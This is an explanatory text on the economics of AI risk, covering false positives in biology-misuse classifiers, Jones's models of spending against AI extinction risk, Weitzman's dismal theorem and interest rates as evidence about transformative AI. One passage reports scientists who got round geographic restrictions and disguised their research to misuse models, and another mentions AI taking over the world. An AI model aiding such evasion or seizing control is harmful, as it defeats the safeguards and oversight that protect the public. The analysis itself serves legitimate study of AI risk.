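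In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. But they still could not use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, because harmless and harmful work can look alike. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

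Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. A company using this classifier has the same difficulty as a criminal looking for the few profitable victims in a large population.

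The filter may still be worth using. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $10 of someone's time, the filter does more good than harm as long as a dangerous request would do more than about $10,000 of harm on average. But $10 could be far too low, because the benefits of research are also uneven. Blocking most of these requests may do little harm, while blocking one of them delays a vaccine. A company that considers the rare user who could do terrible harm should also consider the rare user who could do a great deal of good.

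### Access for approved organisations

Anthropic tries to reduce this burden by offering one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has the strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. R&D World had reported in September that the programme was by invitation only, for selected US organisations, and that Anthropic had developed it with the US government.

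Checking who is asking changes the odds that a request is dangerous before the classifier sees it. If only one request in ten million from approved organisations is dangerous, the same filter would block about 100,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stopped, so it makes sense to loosen the filter for these organisations. The benefit depends on how many good researchers can get approval, which may be harder for a small laboratory with no track record than for a large drug company.

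Vetting also has to deal with people who have real scientific credentials. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including biological research that it had blocked. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the company described the cases as notable, not typical, misuse. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company had identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. The people in Anthropic's five case studies were working scientists, some of whom had got round geographic restrictions on the models or disguised the purpose of their research.

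A trial of novices provides little evidence about such people, and a check on their qualifications might not have excluded them. Anthropic could not be certain that any of them meant harm, so it doesn't know whether blocking them prevented a weapon or only delayed ordinary research.

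## Spending against AI extinction risk: an expected-value calculation

One rare outcome can dominate an average if it is bad enough, just as a few dangerous users can account for nearly all the expected harm from biological misuse. Someone who goes by expected value will therefore pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of such an outcome, even without maximin or a security mindset.

Economists have seldom made this calculation for human extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed why in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, May 2026). He thinks economists' tools suit small changes, risks that have a price, and outcomes within a familiar range. Societies usually recover even from wars and pandemics, but extinction ends everything that would have followed. Extinction also leaves no record from which to estimate its probability.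 Leigh still prefers using cost-benefit analysis to abandoning it, because it makes people consider the size of the loss.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, which on average would save one life. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. US government agencies use figures of about this size when they evaluate safety rules.

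Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, applied the same figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That exceeds annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. He cites Covid as a precedent, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

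The calculation is selfish, in that it counts only people who are already alive. It also says nothing yet about whether spending would work.

### Jones's condition

Suppose a person spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes *c*. The risk of extinction is δ, which falls as *x* rises, and the rest of the person's life is worth *V*. One more dollar of spending costs a dollar of consumption and brings a fall in risk multiplied by *V*. It makes sense to keep spending until these are equal:

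1 = (fall in δ per extra dollar) × V.

Multiplying both sides by x/c, and multiplying and dividing the right side by δ, gives

x/c = η × δ × V/c,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Spending relative to consumption should therefore equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life in years of consumption.

Jones puts the last figure at about 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. He takes the risk to be 1% and thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. The result is

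0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

A 1% increase in spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. That is a fall of one in a million, worth $10 to each person. If 1% of the budget should cost $10 per person, the whole budget should be $1,000 per person, or about 1.8% of $56,000.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

Jones then replaces the fixed effectiveness with a formula. In his baseline, half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's control. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, a second year's GDP would remove half of what remained, and so on. The danger comes after ten years, and people can spend to reduce it in each of those years.

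The best share in this model is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
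| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as everyone now alive | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Leigh calls the 8.1% figure Jones's baseline, but it is the average of the simulations.

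Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar returns less than a dollar in benefits. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the value of removing all the removable risk (about 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline) by the effect of spending a year's GDP (0.5) and by the number of years (10). People should spend something if the result is above 1, and here it is 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and they should spend nothing.

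### A cost that seems to be missing

The test seems to contain a mistake. Jones is right to multiply the benefit by ten to account for ten years of spending, but the March 2025 version of his model appears to count the cost of only one year.

The baseline fails a simple cost-benefit check. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000 per person.

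Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% is then about right for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With his other inputs unchanged, people should spend nothing until the risk reaches about 2.4%. Most runs of his simulation would also give zero spending. The simpler estimate falls too, from $1,000 a year to $100, or 0.18% of consumption. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

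The argument for large precautions still holds after this correction, but only if the risk is higher, or spending more effective, than Jones assumed. Even $100 a year from every American would come to about $34 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that about $50 million went toward reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly grown since then, but it would have to have grown several hundredfold to reach $34 billion.

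### Where the inputs come from

Jones offers the 1% figure as a reasonable benchmark rather than a measurement. He notes that the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels of risk, optimal spending in his corrected model would be 8% to 16% of GDP a year. But the survey questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and were not limited to the next ten years.

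Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several doubts about the survey when he discussed the paper at a conference. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists known biases in such answers, including the effect of a question's framing and a tendency to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may write 5% because it looks like a small number. In the corrected model, a 5% risk calls for spending about 8% of GDP a year, and a 0.5% risk calls for spending nothing. Cowen had asked for a model of AI risk that people could test against data, but the most important number in this model comes from opinion.

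The evidence on effectiveness is weaker still. Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so nobody knows whether it would remove half of the removable risk, nearly all of it or none. Jones tries almost every possibility and gives each the same weight, which is a choice of prior. Even a high estimate of risk doesn't justify much spending if the spending would be ineffective. Someone as pessimistic about AI safety research as Yudkowsky's Coral is about the drone company would put the risk near 100% and η near zero. Jones's formula would then give them little reason to spend on safety, though it would give them a reason to stop building.

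Lashkari also questions the comparison with Covid, which had identifiable deaths and well-defined costs. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and he puts US spending on preventing it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it is developed. Slower development could deprive people of years of growth and better medicine, and Jones's budget doesn't include those losses.

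### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones had considered those benefits in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, another year of running the AI therefore carries an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings growth of 10%, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should switch the AI off once that ratio reaches ten. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start and they should never switch it on.

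How soon people reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. People would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had taken a 4% risk of extinction.

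In a second model, people make the choice once and face all the risk immediately. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why even infinite wealth may be worth so little. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's and death counts as 0. People today are at 6, and no amount of money can take them past 7. If they could otherwise expect to stay at 6, they would accept a risk of up to 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the gain anyway, which cuts the limit to 7%. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* for effective altruists similarly adds growth without AI to the first model,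 which in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15.

Longer lives have no such ceiling. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. On this view, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones accepts that many people disagree. Leigh's distinction is a good reason to disagree, since the world can recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from extinction.

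Caring more about the future doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. With infinite consumption, a risk aversion of 3 and very little discounting of later years, the acceptable risk is 0.9% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, because a long future is at stake, but 91% if AI halves them, because everyone in that future would live longer.

Economists can't determine the right degree of risk aversion from the data. Lashkari notes that when incomes rise by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's model that implies a risk aversion of only 0.3 to 0.8, at which people would accept almost any gamble for infinite wealth. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, based on other studies of how people behave. Jones finds the conclusions at 1 and below unappealing, and says this fits economists' usual focus on higher values. Unappealing conclusions are a fair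 reason to distrust a model, but economists who choose a level of risk aversion because of the conclusions it produces can't then use those conclusions as evidence.

### When the best choice is not to build

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that can do all valuable work better than people. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future at 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

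Under some settings, the planner rejects the technology. With a risk aversion of 2, even a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is too much. In the baseline, the planner would also refuse to build an AI whose danger kept rising with consumption. But with a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner often accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

These limits depend heavily on the level of consumption assumed to be the minimum for survival. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being from this minimum, and their results fit a value of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or one dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000 a year. On this scale, people in the baseline already have 99.5% of the well-being that consumption could ever bring, so growth is worth almost nothing to them. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, which is closer to the international line for extreme poverty, the same calculation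 would give a limit of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

The two papers thus use ordinary expected-value calculations to support anything from a ban to a reckless gamble, depending on the assumptions. An economist has to choose between these assumptions before calculating whether to build such an AI.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In these models, a catastrophe is a single event with a fixed loss. The damage from climate change, however, could range from mild to extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the most extreme outcomes could dominate the average, an argument known as the dismal theorem.

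It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, meaning its most extreme outcomes. Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. The important question is whether these probabilities fall faster than the harm grows.

Suppose well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption, today's consumption is 1, and death is assigned no value. Losing 90% of consumption lowers well-being by 9, losing 99% lowers it by 99, and losing 99.9% lowers it by 999. If the chances of these losses are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, they add 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999 to the average loss. Each further tenfold drop in consumption, with a tenfold drop in its chance, adds about 0.1, so the average loss grows without limit. If each chance were instead a hundredth of the one before, starting from 1%, the total would be only about 0.1.

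Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid because people can learn very little from experience about events far outside it. They have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary, and this uncertainty raises the probability of extreme outcomes in their forecasts. He guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He based these estimates, which he called unbelievably crude, on 22 climate studies and a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils.

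The economist William Nordhaus published a reply in 2011. In a draft, Nordhaus (2010) says the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. The example supports this, because its average loss becomes finite if the probabilities fall faster or if risk aversion is lower. With a risk aversion of 1, the same series of chances (1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on) gives an average loss of only about 0.03. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

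Setting a finite value on life also removes the infinity. If well-being is 7 − 1/c and death counts as 0, someone whose well-being is 6 can lose at most 6, as long as no outcome is worse than death. The losses in the example then add only 0.06, 0.006, 0.0006 and so on, about 0.07 in total. Jones's spending model values each person's loss from extinction at 180 years of consumption, so avoiding a 1% risk is never worth more than 1.8 years of consumption. In a talk, Jones (2023) described AI and climate change as fat-tailed risks, but his calculation doesn't depend on that assumption.

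Weitzman made his own model finite in much the same way, by setting a value on the survival of civilisation. He admitted that this value was presumably very big and that his results then depended on it. The AI calculation also depends on the value of survival once future people count. If they matter 100 times as much as everyone now alive, avoiding a 1% risk is worth more than 180 years of consumption, and people should spend almost any amount on measures that work. Discounting future lives can shrink the figure again, but Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept.

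### What maximin would recommend

Someone who follows maximin would never build an AI with any chance of causing extinction, however small the chance and however many diseases the AI might cure. The worst outcome of building it is extinction, while the worst outcome of not building it is an ordinary life. But if an asteroid or an engineered virus could also kill everyone, the two worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin provides no reason to choose either option. Someone following maximin would also disregard any help the AI could give in preventing those other disasters.

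Maximin leads to almost the opposite conclusion about safety spending. In Jones's model, some risk remains whatever people do, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without the spending, but people who spent nothing would have consumed more beforehand. A strict follower of maximin, which seems the most cautious rule, would therefore spend nothing, even if $1 per person could cut the risk from 50% to 1%.

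Lashkari suggests a milder rule for people who don't trust any single probability. They consider a range of probabilities, assume the most damaging one and then maximise the average as usual. Someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 10% would plan for 10% and spend about 16% of GDP a year in the corrected model. But someone has to choose the range, and someone who also assumes the worst case for effectiveness, which is that spending achieves nothing, would again spend nothing.

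### Who would pay?

Even if every government accepted the calculation, equilibrium reasoning suggests they would spend too little. Leigh describes human survival as a global public good, since any country that reduces the risk reduces it for all the others. Australia has about one in 300 of the world's people. If it counted only the benefits to its own citizens, it would pay for a safety programme alone only if each dollar spent brought the world at least $300 in benefits. Every government can also hope that another will pay.

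AI companies have a similar problem. They earn money from more capable systems, while most of the benefit of safer ones goes to other people, including rivals. Future generations have the most to lose, but they can't vote, sue or buy anything. Politicians get little credit for disasters that don't happen.

Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the money on safety research.

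## Market prices as evidence about AI risk

Any calculation like Jones's needs a probability of extinction, and his came from researchers' opinions. Market prices are another possible source, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used equilibrium reasoning to infer investors' beliefs about AI from a price.

They chose the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. It is easiest to observe on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, called TIPS in the US.

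### Why wealth and extinction both raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, because the extra money will mean much less to them then. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so the interest rate rises until lending and borrowing match again. In the simplest model, the result is

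r = ρ + δ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the return people want just for waiting. δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and θ is how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones called risk aversion. (Chow and colleagues count δ as part of ρ.)

Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Adding a yearly extinction risk of 5% raises it to 8%. With growth of 30% and no extinction risk, it is 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined.

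An interest rate of 8% could mean that investors expect either a 5% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth, or 7% growth with no risk. In one version of the model, raising the chance that advanced AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moved the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates are therefore evidence about whether AI will transform the world soon, but very weak evidence about whether the change will be good or bad.

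### The historical evidence

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The data start in 1985, the growth periods overlap, and the four economies often grow and slow together, so the data provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent data points would.

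The three economists then turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, and no country's forecasts came close to 30% growth. If θ is 0.5, as these results suggest, 30% growth would give a rate of 16% instead of 31%, which would still be hard to miss.

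Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the paper looks at how individuals respond to the risk of an early death. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Surveys from the Cold War are less helpful because the forum post says that people with a greater fear of nuclear war saved less, while the paper says they saved more.

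### What rates implied in 2022, and what they imply now

For the forum post, Chow and colleagues ran their model with a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the annual chance of transformative AI at 2%, rising to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the real rate.

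The paper concluded that either advanced AI was probably further off than many AI researchers thought, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

Real rates have risen since then. The US ten-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.63% on 6 November 2026 and 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), and 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

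If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, a rate of 2.95% leaves 1.95% for growth and extinction risk together. Ordinary growth of about 2% accounts for all of that, so the rate, taken literally, implies that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction within ten years.

The model is unreliable about the level of rates, though, since it predicted 2.8% for 2022 even without AI. The rise in rates since 2022 may be a better guide. If AI caused the whole 1.35-point rise, investors might now expect either an extra 1.35 points of growth a year or a 1.35% yearly risk of extinction, which comes to about 13% over ten years.

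The rise in interest rates has more ordinary explanations. In September, the economist Menzie Chinn showed in *Is It Real?* (2026) that the year's rise in ten-year rates was mostly in real rates. *Whither Real Rates?*, also on the blog Econbrowser, attributes the rise to government borrowing, slowing growth and a loss of confidence in economic policy. A Reuters column in May attributed part of it to AI, but mainly because companies were investing so much in the technology. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if no investor expects AI to make them extremely rich or kill them.

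The current rate is stronger evidence against some claims than others. If investors saw an even chance that growth would jump from 2% to 30% five years from now, the same model would put the ten-year rate between 7% and 8%. If they saw one chance in ten, the rate would be just under 4%. The current rate therefore seems fairly clear evidence that investors don't hold the first belief, but the effect of the second would be hard to distinguish from that of a large government deficit.

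Extinction risk is even harder to detect. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years, the figure Jones used, adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the ten-year rate. The rate rose nearly three times that much in ten days in November.

### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at how rates change around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, they measured how US bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and repeated the test with 15 days on each side. They also ran the same calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates to see what chance alone would produce.

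Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the expected date of general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress, for which the corrected figures were 0.7% and 4%. A second test, which made different assumptions about timing, gave weaker results of 3% and 12%.

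This is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but rates fell, whereas in the simple theory faster progress towards either abundance or extinction should raise them. Taken at face value, the simplest model implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to believe in 2022 that the yearly chance of such an outcome was at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the low rates at the time.

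Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprisingly large, and discuss several other explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so its bonds would be safer and yield less. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

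The results may also depend on which releases are studied. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after companies released models they kept control of, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. Averaging over all AI news could therefore hide both effects.

### When fear makes people save

The simple formula also leaves out uncertainty. People who are unsure about the future often save more in case it goes badly, which lowers interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. Survivors would badly need their savings, so with θ at 1 this risk would lower the rate by about one percentage point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by about the same amount. If investors feared both, the two effects would cancel and the rate would look normal.

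Chow and colleagues accept that disasters with survivors can lower rates. They think a change as large as 30% growth would outweigh such effects.

The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about AI's effect on interest rates in two papers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are rich when AI arrives will own most of its labour. Everyone therefore competes to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to almost zero. In that model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and workers who fear losing their wages push the safe rate down by putting their savings into safe bonds.

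Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that richer investors have more influence on prices, so interest rates should still rise if a small elite expects to become extremely wealthy. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca's second model is a good answer to the first point, because the people who gain most from AI may not be the ones who set the price of safe bonds.

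### Betting on the end of the world

Investors have little reason to make a bet that pays only after everyone is dead, but Chow and colleagues argue that a bet on interest rates can pay much earlier. If other investors come to expect transformative AI, rates will rise and existing bonds will fall in price. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, and someone who had bet against it would collect while there was still time to spend the money. Paul Christiano has written that he made a similar bet against 30-year government bonds.

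This works only if market prices adjust before the catastrophe. The authors concede that it would fail if an AI took over the world overnight, though they think few people should be confident that this will happen. Their other suggestion, to borrow now and spend the money, doesn't require prices to adjust. Someone who saw a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expected the same income as now, should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%, since there is only a 50% chance they would have to repay.

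The economist Bryan Caplan has made bets on this principle. Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes the latest, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250. If the world still exists on 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017.

Such a bet is a loan, in this case at about 20% a year above inflation. If Colburn gets the same benefit from a dollar at either date, he should expect to gain only if he thinks extinction is more than 50% likely. If a bank would lend to him at 10%, he should borrow from it instead, whatever he thinks about AI, because extinction would cancel that debt too. The bet therefore shows that Colburn is sincere, but someone who put the risk at 10% would be right to turn it down, as would most people with a good credit rating.

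Professional investors have a different problem, because a bet on higher interest rates may take years to pay off. If rates fall first, clients may withdraw their money or lenders may demand repayment. According to one commenter on the forum post, nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes bets on interest rates that could last several years. A trader there who wanted to make one would have to leave and find someone to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

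### Whose beliefs set the price

Another commenter doubted that interest rates reflected any forecast of AI. He argued that prices combine traders' beliefs, so if almost no trader has a probability of transformative AI in mind, prices can't reflect one. Others replied that traders have every reason to look for a probability that matters so much. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. But no trader could collect anything close to that, because selling that many bonds would itself push rates up.

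The commenters also argued about Covid. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members had started preparing for a pandemic. One commenter thought investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading outside China, which arrived at almost exactly that time. In a pandemic, investors could wait for such evidence and still have time to sell.

Competition should also make markets better at judging growth than at judging extinction. An investor who is wrong about growth loses money to people who are right, but one who ignores extinction risk loses nothing by it if humanity survives. Suppose two investors start out equally rich. One believes there is a 5% yearly risk of extinction and spends 6% of her wealth each year, while the other ignores the risk and spends 1%. If the world still exists after twenty years, the second will be nearly three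 times as rich as the first and have that much more influence on prices, even if the first was right about the risk.

A market price also combines many people's beliefs. If people with a tenth of all wealth saw a 5% yearly risk of extinction and everyone else saw none, interest rates would rise by about half a percentage point. They would rise by the same amount if everyone saw a 0.5% yearly risk. Neither rise would be much evidence about whether a particular AI system has a dangerous flaw, because most bondholders have never examined the system.

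### What a worried investor should buy

Cowen returned to the subject in 2026 and challenged people worried about AI risk to name investments that follow from their view. The journalist Matthew Yglesias responded that September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias 2026). He writes that the advice he has had from people who worry about AI risk is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic that paid partly in stock, which he didn't. Some recommended options that pay off if the whole stock market rises very fast.

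Yglesias explains that people worried about AI believe it will become enormously powerful and might then kill everyone. Only the first belief matters for choosing investments, and the opposite view for an investor is that AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing that worriers and optimists end up with the same portfolio, and he expected that Cowen would not be satisfied.

Some arithmetic supports Yglesias. Suppose that if people survive, a chip maker's shares will triple and a government bond will return 10%, and that if everyone dies, both will be worth nothing. The shares are the better purchase whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%, though a higher chance is a reason to save less.

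For the same reason, high share prices for AI companies don't show that investors think AI is safe. Chow and colleagues point out that these prices aren't even a clear sign of confidence in AI, because rapid growth should raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

Cowen's challenge is harder to answer for people who expect serious trouble short of extinction. Someone who thinks an AI disaster will probably frighten governments into shutting down the largest AI projects can bet against shares in chip makers. If the prediction is right, those shares will fall sharply, and that person will still be alive to collect.
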